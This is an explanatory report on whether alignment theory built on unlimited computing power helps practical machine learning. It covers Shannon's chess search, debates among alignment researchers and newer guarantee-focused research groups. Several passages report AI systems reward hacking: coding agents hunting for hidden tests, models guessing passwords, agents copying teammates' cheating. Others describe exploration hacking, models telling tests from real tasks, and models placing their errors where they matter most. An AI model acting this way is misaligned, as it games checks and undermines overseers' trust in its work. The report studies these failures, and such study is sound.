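# Whether alignment theory that assumes unlimited computing power can inform practical machine learning

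## What it means to study alignment with unlimited computing power

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Most people who work on it study real systems. They train a language model, look for bad behaviour and change the training. A smaller group works on theory and asks what procedure would produce an aligned system if computing power were unlimited. They reason that someone who cannot describe a correct procedure even under that assumption is unlikely to find one that runs on real computers. Researchers disagree about how much this theory has helped, or could help, the people who train actual models.

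### Training and reward hacking

Training a large language model starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the billions of numbers inside a neural network until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides the next stage, post-training, into three types. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. The other two types mostly use reinforcement learning: the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between answers, developers fit a second model to predict those choices, and this reward model scores the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an ordinary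 program scores them by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. For open-ended tasks, a language model can grade each answer against a list of explicit criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes.

Whichever scorer developers use, the score is only a proxy for what they want, and training pushes the model towards the score. The standard failure that results is reward hacking, in which the model scores well on the training signal without doing what developers meant the signal to measure. Learned reward models are especially vulnerable to it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, puts the human-feedback stage last so that the model spends less time under pressure to game the reward. Program checks are harder to game, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the switch to them as removing one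 source of reward hacking. Other sources remain. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's version history and then across the file system for hidden tests, mostly on the hardest problems.

The habit can start from a flaw in a training task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tasks that opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so models that guessed common passwords had an advantage. Anthropic then built a test from tasks without that flaw, and the models tried to guess credentials in every run. The company removed the faulty tasks from later training.

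AI models now differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI safety company Gray Swan, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with wide margins of error. The gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, though the test can detect only the kinds of shortcut its designers thought to look for.

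### Shannon's chess machine

Chess is the usual example of a problem that is easy with unlimited computing power and very hard without it. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described how a machine could, in principle, play a perfect game. The machine lists every legal move in the current position, every reply to each of those moves, and so on until every line of play has ended in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line does end, because the rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backwards from these results, giving each position the value of the best position that the player to move can reach from it. When it gets back to the current position, it has found the result of perfect play and a move that secures it.

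Shannon also worked out how long this would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one reply by Black give roughly 30 × 30, or about 10³, possibilities. Forty such pairs, the length of a typical game, give (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to calculate its first move. His own figures actually give more than 10¹⁰⁶ years, since a year contains about 3 × 10¹³ microseconds.

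The full search is an unlimited-computing solution (an "unbounded solution" in the literature), meaning a fully specified procedure that would solve a problem if an arbitrarily large computer ran it. The hard part is specifying the procedure fully. Game theorists had already proved that every chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw, but neither that theorem on its own nor an instruction to "pick the strongest move" provides a way to tell which. Shannon's search specifies every step, and a programmer could write it in a page or two of code.

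For practical play, Shannon kept the backward calculation but started it from positions a few moves ahead instead of from the end of the game. The machine would estimate how good each of those positions was and treat the estimates as if they were final results. The estimates came from a formula that counted material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn) and made small corrections for mobility and weak pawns. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

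According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's chess computer was evaluating 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in a match in May 1997, 47 years later. That is about 200 times the pace Shannon had imagined, but a full search would still take around 10¹⁰⁴ years to choose the first move, even if each evaluation could settle a whole line of play. Progress came from better ways of searching a small part of the tree. Early programmers preferred to examine only the moves that looked important, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, until faster hardware and more efficient algorithms in the 1970s favoured programs that examined every move to a limited depth. One such algorithm, alpha-beta pruning, skips lines that cannot affect the final choice. IBM's team also improved the evaluation formula and hired more grandmasters as advisers.

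Some unlimited-computing solutions are much further from a usable one than others. In Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes shows who can win, and Shannon mentions an existing machine that played it perfectly. Alignment is at the other extreme, because nobody has written a program that researchers agree would be aligned even on an unlimited computer. The chess search works because the rules label every finished game as a win, a loss or a draw, but no rule labels every possible course of events by how well it matches what a user intended. Reward hacking occurs when developers supply a label that is only roughly right, and a more thorough search would find the flaws in that label more reliably.

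### Three idealisations

An idealised model is a simplified setting that leaves out real constraints. People often confuse three different simplifications by calling them all "unlimited computing", which is understandable because Shannon's chess search contains all three.

Unlimited computing power removes only the limits on calculation, so it does not supply missing information. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces, even an infinitely fast machine has to guess where the opponent's pieces are.

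A theory can be unrealistic about the world in which an agent acts, as well as about its computing power. In chess, both players know the rules and see the whole board, and the position doesn't change while the machine calculates. No move can damage the machine or rewrite its program. Theorists often make a similar assumption about agents in general, treating the agent as separate from its environment except for the observations it receives and the actions it takes. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, combines this separation with unlimited computing power. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, and may be able to alter its own files or the record that holds its score. More computing power doesn't correct a model that leaves this out.

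Worst-case assumptions, by contrast, make the theorist's problem harder. In Shannon's calculation, Black always finds the reply that hurts White most, so White can get at least the calculated result against any opponent. But a machine that plays this way passes up gambles that would beat a careless opponent sooner. Worst-case reasoning doesn't require a large computer, either. An engineer can use it with pencil and paper to choose a lift cable that will hold a full car with a safety margin.

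The distinction matters when someone objects that a theoretical result is unrealistic. If the result assumes too much computing power, a good approximation may solve the problem, as it did in chess. If the setting is wrong, the result may describe a different kind of object from the one developers have built, and a closer approximation would not help. A proof that a method works in the worst case also covers milder cases, as long as the other assumptions hold, but a proof that a method can fail in the worst case doesn't establish whether the failure ever occurs in practice.

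### Three conceptual questions

Theorists who start from the unlimited case hold that researchers can study at least three questions about alignment without today's machine learning.

One question is what counts as correct reasoning. A reasoning norm is a standard for good reasoning that applies to any reasoner, human or machine. Suppose that 1 patient in 100 has a disease, and that a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy patients. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being ill, or about 8%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answer whether a doctor, a spreadsheet or a neural network applies it. Anyone who wants an AI system to reason well, or who wants to predict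 how a very capable one will reason, would like a standard of this sort for every kind of belief, but Bayes' rule alone does not provide one.

Another question is how far decomposition can go, meaning how many hard cognitive tasks can be split into smaller ones that weaker or better-understood reasoners can do. Auditors split up the work of checking a large company's accounts. One compares invoices with payments, another adds up a branch's totals, and a third matches those totals to the published figure, so nobody has to hold the whole ledger in mind. It is much less obvious how a team would split the job of judging whether a novel's ending works. The question matters for alignment because human feedback stops working once people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. If hard judgements can be split into pieces that people can handle, then people can supervise a system whose work none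 of them could check alone.

The remaining question is about alignment-preserving composition, which means combining aligned agents, or having one build its successor, so that the result is also aligned. A homeowner faces a similar problem when a trusted builder hires subcontractors. The subcontractors may not be as honest as the builder, and even if they are, they can still leave the house with drains that do not connect if each attends only to their own job.

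Developers who build groups of AI agents now also face the question of whether fully aligned parts can make a misaligned whole. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the agents were not fully aligned to begin with. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would count, a third cheated in the first round, before they had any example to copy. The experiments therefore leave the question open, but they show that testing agents one at a time is a poor guide to how a group will behave.

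### Four kinds of transfer

Here, "transfer" means any of four things theory can give practice: a failure identified in advance, a method design, a guarantee with testable conditions, or a clearer concept. Arguments about whether theory is useful often go wrong because the two sides have different kinds of transfer in mind. The categories are specific to this report and aren't standard in the field.

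A theorist names a failure in advance by describing a specific way systems could go wrong before anyone sees it happen in a real one. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, note that researchers found most known cases of reward hacking after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. Theorists who warn of a failure earlier show developers where to look, but they earn no such credit for redescribing a known fault. Shannon warned, before he had a chess program to test, that counting pieces in the middle of an exchange of queens is meaningless, because one side is a queen ahead for only one move.

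A method design from the theory transfers when practitioners build it and run it on a real system, as chess programmers did with the backward calculation. It still counts as transferring if it works less well in practice than it does in theory.

A guarantee with testable conditions is a theorem that certain behaviour follows from conditions someone can check on an actual system. For example, alpha-beta pruning is guaranteed to find a move exactly as good as the one an unpruned search finds, given the same depth and evaluation formula. A theorem about reasoners with infinite time does not qualify unless somebody extends it to reasoners with finite time. Of the four, this kind of guarantee is the most valuable and probably the hardest to get.

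Theory can replace a vague notion with a concept exact enough to use. "A winning position" might once have meant one that looked good to a strong player, but in game theory it came to mean a position from which a player can force a win against any defence. Claims that theory has clarified a concept are easy to make and hard to refute, so they count only where practitioners have used the concept to build or measure something they could not have specified without it.

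## The argument for solving the unlimited-computing version first

The case for starting with unlimited computing power is that any solution to the limited problem also solves the unlimited one. A procedure that works within a fixed budget, such as one day in one data centre, still works when the budget is removed, because the extra power can go unused. So if a problem cannot be solved with unlimited computing power, it cannot be solved with any limited amount, however large.

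The most direct use of this logic is to show that something can't be done. If a goal is out of reach under favourable assumptions, it is also out of reach under harsher ones. Nayebi (2025), a machine-learning researcher, looks for impossibility results and complexity barriers in best-case settings, then for practical methods that avoid them.

Most alignment theorists, however, argue from what people know, not from what exists. They reason that because nobody can describe a solution that uses unlimited computing power, nobody has a practical one. But people can have a procedure that works without knowing that it works. Training recipes are fully specified procedures, and one of today's might already produce a model that would stay aligned, even though nobody could prove it. The argument rules out only the case in which somebody knows that a practical method solves the problem while nobody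 knows of any method that would solve it with unlimited computing power. It therefore limits how confident developers can be that a recipe works, but it doesn't show that every recipe fails.

### Poe and the chess automaton

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the stronger claim that people who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about what a solution has to do.

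His example is Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote an essay in 1836 about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued correctly that a man was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last, since the opponent may do anything. Poe had noticed the branching of possible moves, which is exactly what makes chess hard to compute. But he lacked the idea of searching through the branches, so he would not have known how to make even a faster machine play chess.

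Shannon had that idea in 1950. Yudkowsky attributes the difference mainly to what Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had learned in between about the nature of computation. They worked it out with blackboards and mathematics, before general-purpose computers existed.

Yudkowsky also describes a programmer who believes that a chess machine should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". The programmer first writes the code that displays the board and reads the player's moves, using random numbers for goodness. The programmer discovers that "ideal goodness" was a name for something they did not understand only when they try to write the code that calculates it. Someone who has learned to recognise this kind of confusion can discover it much faster by trying to write a rough program on a whiteboard. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers would get stuck in the same way if they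 tried to write a program for a benevolent AI, even for a computer larger than the universe.

Machine learning can get around some confusion of this kind. Nobody has written down complete rules for telling a cat from a dog, but developers have built programs that do it by specifying a learning procedure and supplying labelled photographs. A modern Poe could train a chess program without first understanding what good play consists of. But this works only where developers have a correct label or score to train on, which they lack in alignment.

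Yudkowsky accepts that his argument applies only to problems that people are really confused about. Nobody needs a theory of how an infinitely fast computer would steer a car across a perfect plane, because engineers already have working code for driverless cars. Researchers who think current AI methods need only a few adjustments to become safe will see alignment the same way, and he expects them to have little sympathy for basic work in simplified settings.

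### Treating computing and prediction as cheap

John Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, uses the same relaxation to decide which parts of alignment deserve attention. He advises starting with whatever restricts the plan most. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles doesn't need to plan around petrol stations first, because there are plenty everywhere, but the driver of an electric car has to think about charging points early because they restrict the route. Computing power and data are both growing quickly, so Wentworth treats as easy any problem that more of either would solve. This includes prediction, because with enough of both, researchers know in principle how to predict as well as the data allow, for instance by applying Bayes' rule to detailed physical models. He then looks at the problems that remain.

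Much of the alignment problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. A hospital manager who wants to cut waiting times could use a perfect predictor to find out exactly how each possible policy would change the recorded waiting time. The best policy on that measure might be to stop registering patients. Better prediction would not help, because the manager asked about recorded waiting times rather than actual ones. Wentworth sees the same pattern in ordinary data science, where the hard part is usually turning what a client wants into a prediction problem and collecting the right data.

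The assumption about data is more generous than the one about computing, because developers can buy more computing but not correct ratings of work that no person can judge. A theorist who assumes an unlimited supply of those ratings leaves out much of the problem of supervising advanced AI.

In a comment on the post, John Maxwell objected that some failures appear only in the limit of unlimited computing power. For example, theorists suspect that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, could give dangerous predictions, although existing algorithms show no such fault. Maxwell thought the important question was whether scaling up any algorithm would produce such a failure or whether it was a quirk of one algorithm. Wentworth replied that removing a constraint lets theorists use new tools but doesn't require them to. If Solomonoff induction causes trouble and theorists can simply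 avoid it, the trouble is easy to fix. Wentworth considered a problem a good candidate for being hard only when nobody knows how to solve it even with every tool allowed.

The reply is correct, and it narrows the claim in Wentworth's original post. The post suggested asking what would go wrong if the part of a system that models the world used Bayesian updating or an approximation to Solomonoff induction. That exercise can identify candidate problems, but showing that one is hard also requires looking for a different algorithm that avoids it.

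Researchers should work first on a gap in the unlimited case only if they have some reason to expect that filling it would help them find a practical method. Donald Hobson gave one such reason in another comment. He argued that efficient, comprehensible algorithms often approach some simple ideal as their resources grow, and that the ideal is usually easier to find than the approximation. For example, brute-force search is a simpler idea than the method that trains neural networks. Chess fits this account, though it is a favourable case because its rules clearly define who has won.

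### When the relaxation fails

The relation S(c) ⊆ S(∞) holds only if lifting the limit changes nothing else. In practice, theorists can easily change something else by accident.

A good solution to a problem with limited computing power can fail when computing power is unlimited. Banks, for example, protect their messages with codes that an attacker could break by trying every key, but this would take far longer than the age of the universe. The codes would still work if only the bank had unlimited computing power, but if everyone had it, the attacker could read the messages. An alignment method would fail in the same way if it relied on an AI system being unable to work something out, such as which of its tasks were secretly tests. When Yudkowsky describes idealised reward-seeking agents, he guards against this by giving unlimited computing power to the agent but not to its environment.

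Competitiveness is another reason an alignment method can work with limited computing power but fail with unlimited computing power. It requires an aligned system to do nearly as well as an unaligned one without using many more resources. Suppose people check every plan that an aligned system proposes. The system might keep up with an unaligned rival that considers a thousand plans, but it would fall far behind one that considers every possible plan.

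A theorist can avoid both problems by giving unlimited computing power only to the aligned system. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2018 that this makes the problem too easy. He was replying to Wei Dai in the comments on Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Dai, 2018). Dai had proposed calling an AI "X% aligned" if, with infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano argued that such an AI would face no competitive pressure and so would not need to take risks. He thought the likely solution would be to learn accurate emulations of human brains and run them very fast, which has little in common with promising approaches to alignment.

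A solution to the unlimited-computing problem does not have to resemble any solution to the limited one. Even the brain-emulation answer requires enough data about brains to build the emulations, as well as computing power.

Dai did not see the difficulty, since fast brain emulations seemed to fit Christiano's own informal definition, on which an aligned AI is one that tries to do what its user wants. Dai suggested that researchers could first agree on what alignment means without practical limits, and define "competitively aligned" or "feasibly aligned" afterwards. Christiano replied that such a definition covers only how a system would behave with infinite computing, and implies nothing about how it behaves in the real world. They had been discussing mistakes an AI makes because its model of people is imperfect. Christiano considered these mistakes extremely important in practice, but they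 would disappear under Dai's definition. He suggested the name "asymptotically aligned" for the idealised property and kept "aligned" for systems as developers build them. The exchange led to his post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018).

Christiano's argument is stronger. Dai was right that researchers can leave practical constraints out of a definition and add them later, but this helps only if the idealised answer is still useful once they add them.

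### Solutions that are too easy

Yudkowsky also worried that assuming unlimited computing could remove the confusing part of a problem. In his main example, an AI system designs a successor meant to keep the same goals. A theorist could suppose that the system simulates the successor exactly, traces every consequence of building it, and goes ahead if the consequences are good. This works with unlimited computing, but it doesn't explain how a reasoner could trust another mind that it can't simulate, which is the confusing part. Yudkowsky treated a paper that was very easy to write as a warning sign.

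Yudkowsky's remedy is to say exactly what is wrong with the easy answer and turn the objection into a new requirement. An exact simulator must be larger than whatever it simulates, so a system that checked its successors by simulating them could only build ones smaller than itself. The new requirement is that the system approve its successor by reasoning about it in general terms, without working out every action it will take. Theorists next considered agents that search for a mathematical proof that a successor will behave well, but they did not know how to make even an idealised version work as they wanted. He counted that as progress, because the difficulty had not been visible in the earlier model.

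He conceded that the difficulty might come from using strict logic and might not affect agents that reason with probabilities. In that case, he wrote, critics should show how probabilities remove it. That is a reasonable challenge, but Wentworth's reply to Maxwell also applies here: trouble with one way of reasoning does not show that the problem is hard.

The same remedy partly answers Christiano. A theorist can turn each objection to brain emulation into a requirement. Two such objections are that developers are unlikely to have emulations when they need them, and that a rival that trains neural networks directly would get ahead. But each requirement restores a constraint that the theorist had removed, and after enough requirements the theorist is working on something close to the practical problem. Choosing which constraints to restore takes judgement, and the relaxation argument doesn't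 help with that choice.

Another pitfall is to hide the confusion inside an undefined term. Theorists can fully specify an ideal agent such as AIXI, which stands apart from its environment, but a real agent might drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist could try to allow for this by writing

value of action *a* = expected reward from *a* + *D*(*a*),

where *D*(*a*) stands for the value of everything *a* does to the agent's own hardware and thinking. The formula looks complete, but nobody can run it, because it includes no rule for calculating *D*. In the exchange with Dai, Christiano sketched a definition of "asymptotically aligned" with a similar gap, though he pointed it out himself. The system was to make the best decisions according to the operator's "preferences", a word he described as a stand-in for a concept that nobody had yet defined.

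Finally, nobody can run an unlimited-computing solution, so mistakes that would show up as soon as a program ran can survive for years. Work on the successor problem stayed entirely on paper for about nine years. Yudkowsky argued in defence that the AI systems of the time could not naturally represent problems such as an agent reasoning about its own redesign. That defence has weakened because coding agents now search for hidden tests and copy one another's cheating, so experimenters can directly study some misbehaviour that theorists once had to imagine.

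### Studying where existing methods lead

In 2025 Jesse Hoogland, of the alignment research group Timaeus, described a version of the argument that starts from methods developers already use. It builds on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods that can use more computing tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Hoogland concluded that safety methods should also improve as computing grows, so researchers need to know how each method behaves when it has ample resources.

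Hoogland took the division of labour from a talk by Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Theorists work out what a training method would produce given enough computing power and data, usually under simplifying assumptions. Experimenters check whether the theory's conditions hold in real systems, including whether training has come close to its end point.

Some methods give bad results if taken far enough. For example, if developers keep training against a fixed reward model, reward hacking eventually makes the answers worse even as their scores rise.

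Yudkowsky and Wentworth ask whether any procedure would work, so restricting the analysis to one algorithm weakens their argument. Hoogland's version concerns one method at a time, so the restriction does no harm, but a bad result counts against only that method. A good result is useful only if real training gets close enough to the end point that the theorist studied. Hoogland thought that researchers probably need both approaches.

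The UK AI Security Institute built a research agenda on this idea in 2025. Its Alignment Team seeks "asymptotic guarantees", meaning proofs that a training process will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The team presents this as a middle course between experiments on current models, which may be too weak to establish that later ones are safe, and full mathematical verification of an AI system, which may be too hard to achieve.

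Such a proof may not carry over to a real model, for two reasons. First, training may never reach the end point, for example because a model avoids trying the behaviour that training would reward, which is known as exploration hacking. Second, a typical guarantee allows a small error rate. If that rate is one in a thousand, a model that gives a million answers may get a thousand wrong. Standard theory treats these errors as random, in which case they might do little damage. But UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where to fail, and it could then concentrate its errors where they matter most.

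Irving gave another reason for theory in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Nobody can yet run experiments on superintelligent systems, but theorists can model one mathematically and ask whether a method of supervision would still work. He said current models can sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, so researchers can learn little from experiments on them about a debate with hundreds of exchanges. He also said researchers can't currently prove that any method for supervising increasingly capable models would work, even in a toy setting.

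Assuming unlimited computing can hide difficulties as well as isolate them, as one of Irving's own examples shows. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find its flaw. Debaters with unlimited computing would have found the flaw, so a theorist who assumed they had it would have missed the problem. Irving told 80,000 Hours that experiments revealed the problem first, and that a theoretical model of it was easy to write down afterwards.

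Irving, Hoogland and several colleagues founded a nonprofit, Resolution, in June 2026 to pursue theory and experiments together. They intend to prove guarantees under explicit assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to move practice as close to those assumptions as they can, even where the assumptions don't strictly hold. They expect their proofs to concern toy settings, so further experiments would always add some confidence. They acknowledge that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the largest models. Their main funder has nevertheless committed $108 million to the approach, plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

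The older approach continues inside the same organisation. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes a group, including Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, that will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's. The group will look for new theory about how minds work in general that isn't tied to a particular training method. Gillen doubts that this work, or most other AI safety research, will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to slowing the race to build it.

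## The dispute over whether theories of ideal agents apply to machine learning

Resolution's main funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. In its earlier years it had strong reservations about agent foundations, the study of the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision-making. Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, explained these reservations in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for its version of this research. Dewey's review began a long public argument over whether a theory of ideal agents would help anyone build or repair a real AI system.

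### Dewey's challenge

MIRI's researchers wanted to describe an agent that reasons well about a world it is part of, and they left efficiency for later. They asked how such an agent should learn from observation and how it should make decisions when other agents can copy or predict it. They also asked what probability it should give to a mathematical claim it has no time to prove, and how it can trust a more powerful agent that it can't simulate.

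Dewey and his colleagues spent over 100 hours trying to write down how this work would make AI safer, and came back to a simple argument. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. Developers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes when designing one, and even a minor mistake is likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. So developers should start by working out that description. The argument rests on the general idea that people who understand what they are building are safer from unforeseen problems, rather than on any particular failure.

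Dewey accepted that the stakes were high and that existing formal theories were unsatisfying. But he gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's research would significantly help people build aligned systems, even if they did little other alignment research. He put the chance at about 10% after allowing for the other research he expected.

MIRI was looking for what Dewey called complete axiomatic descriptions, sets of axioms that fully describe some part of reasoning. His most pointed objection was that he could not find a single case in which anyone had used such a description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design the system so that the problem never arose. Even an explanation after the fact would have counted. AIXI and Solomonoff induction came very close to what MIRI wanted, but neither seemed to have helped with a real system. Two accomplished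 machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. He allowed that people might simply not have tried hard enough.

In theory, someone could correctly describe a neural network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but Dewey doubted that this would tell anyone how the network works or how it might fail. He also suspected that any approximation practical to run would lose most of the properties that made Solomonoff induction attractive.

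Dewey also gave some weight to expert opinion. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the foundation's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI. This is weaker evidence than the lack of applications. Dewey himself believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

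Dewey lowered his figure from 20% to 10% because he had hopes for a rival approach, in which developers train a system to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would then have to follow from a series of approved steps. If a lack of theory caused trouble, Dewey expected some of it to show up early, in systems too weak to do much damage. Wei Dai objected in the comments that the approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Developers have since moved partly away from it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores the final answer, and nobody has to approve the steps leading to it. This weakens Dewey's reason for halving the figure, but not his reasons for starting as low as 20%.

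### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied in the comments that Dewey had summarised the case fairly, but he restated the claim about minor mistakes. He said that many choices that look small early in a design can make the finished system very hard to align. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing its length at the start. A program that copies such text without checking its length can run past the end of its memory and overwrite other data, and attackers were still exploiting this decades later.

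The example shows that a small choice can cause harm for a very long time. It is weaker evidence for working out the theory first, because programmers learned how dangerous the choice was by running C programs.

Soares didn't expect most serious flaws to end in catastrophe. He thought a badly flawed design would most likely fail to work, or be so obviously misaligned that a careful team would refuse to release it. The team might then have no idea how to align the system in any reasonable time.

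Soares answered the point about missing applications by saying that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as searching through possible futures and preferring simple hypotheses. He cited the work of Bayes, Shannon and Turing, and Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect, as better examples of useful theory. He expected a good theory of uncertainty about mathematics to help in the way that Bayesian reasoning already helps machine learning.

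Bayesian reasoning does help. Developers often stop a network from fitting noise by adding a penalty for large weights, so that training minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum of the squared weights).

Bayes' rule gives the same formula if the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the data and one assumes in advance that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. The narrower the curve, the larger λ should be. The theory explains what the penalty means and why it works.

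But Bayes' rule covers one part of good reasoning, not a whole AI system, so the example doesn't meet Dewey's challenge. It supports the more modest claim that a theory of ideal reasoning can help people who build learning systems. Soares also picked his example from theories that had succeeded, and neither he nor Dewey counted the elegant theories of reasoning that produced nothing useful.

Dewey asked for an example of a failure that the research would address. Soares answered that MIRI had some kinds of failure in mind. A system's target might match the intended one while the system is weak but diverge as it grows stronger, or a system might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. But he expected each piece of theory to help somewhat with many failures, and seldom to correspond to a single one. He may be right, but outsiders then have little way to check progress before the theory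 is finished.

### Whether intelligence has simple laws

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, coined the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset he thought lay behind MIRI's research. People have argued about it since, and *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, records that they also disagree about what the dispute is.

Ngo compared intelligence to two scientific concepts, momentum and fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write down a short equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. The realists, as Ngo described them, think that intelligence resembles momentum. They find it natural that there should be an ideal decision theory, or one correct degree of belief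 for any given evidence. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness. He later restated the disagreement as one about how much people can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems they actually worry about.

One critic replied that biologists do study fitness mathematically, for example with evolutionary game theory. Ngo answered that such theories yield only very general conclusions, such as that species evolve faster when predators are around. The equivalent for AI might be that agents with more computing power do better in unfamiliar surroundings, which doesn't help anyone make an agent safe. Others pointed out that engineers built aircraft without a full theory of birds, and that someone who designs a machine from scratch can choose a design simple enough for theory to cover. That reply is fair if developers are free to choose the design, but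 it is weaker for today's models, which are produced by a training process that nobody fully understands.

Abram Demski, then at MIRI, said the question hardly affected his reasons. He didn't believe in one true rationality, but he was still confused about concepts such as agency and thought safety work fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked him about three claims: that researchers can learn more about ideal agents, that this will let them build AI systems they understand better, and that it will happen in time to affect real ones. Shah accepted the first, partly accepted the second and rejected the third. Demski said his view had something in common with all three but was closest to another possibility Shah had raised, that success is unlikely but current ways of building AI are so likely to end badly that he saw no other way to reduce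 the risk.

Two people can agree that a theory will probably fail and still disagree about whether to pursue it, because one of them thinks the alternatives are more likely to work.

### From theory to machine learning to advanced AI

Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, tried to clarify the disagreement by distinguishing three things MIRI might have hoped to get from highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Researchers might want only to become less confused, so they could spot and fix problems more easily. They might want a theory precise enough for someone to build an agent from the ground up and understand it. Or they might want a theory that predicts how any agent will behave, including a neural network that nobody designed by hand.

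A theory of all agents requires that people can understand and predict how every system will act. Building one agent is much less demanding, because the builder needs only one system whose actions people can understand and predict.

Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022) added to the list the modest claim that the research has some incidental value. They found nobody at MIRI who had argued for predicting arbitrary agents, although some critics seemed to be attacking that goal. John Wentworth did want to make such predictions. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, saying that physicists could in principle calculate everything about a gas from the laws governing its particles but could predict very little that way in practice.

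The case for making agent foundations the top priority then comes down to a logical formula, which Rice gives as

A and (B or (C and D) or E).

The dispute involves five claims, labeled A to E. A is that safety methods aimed directly at machine learning are unpromising. B is that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help people align advanced AI. C is that people can find a precise theory of rationality, and D is that a precise theory would help them align advanced AI. E is that people can find a theory that predicts how arbitrary agents behave. If A is false, the other claims don't matter for setting priorities. Dewey was addressing A when he halved his estimate, and Demski's reason for carrying on also concerned A.

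Shah rejected B. In his view, an imprecise theory can support something one level above it but not two, and there are two steps here, from the theory to machine learning and from machine learning to advanced AI. Software engineers can stack many more levels, such as an app running on an operating system, which runs on a processor made of transistors, because each level behaves almost exactly as specified. Shah thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise for this, though he described his confidence as weak.

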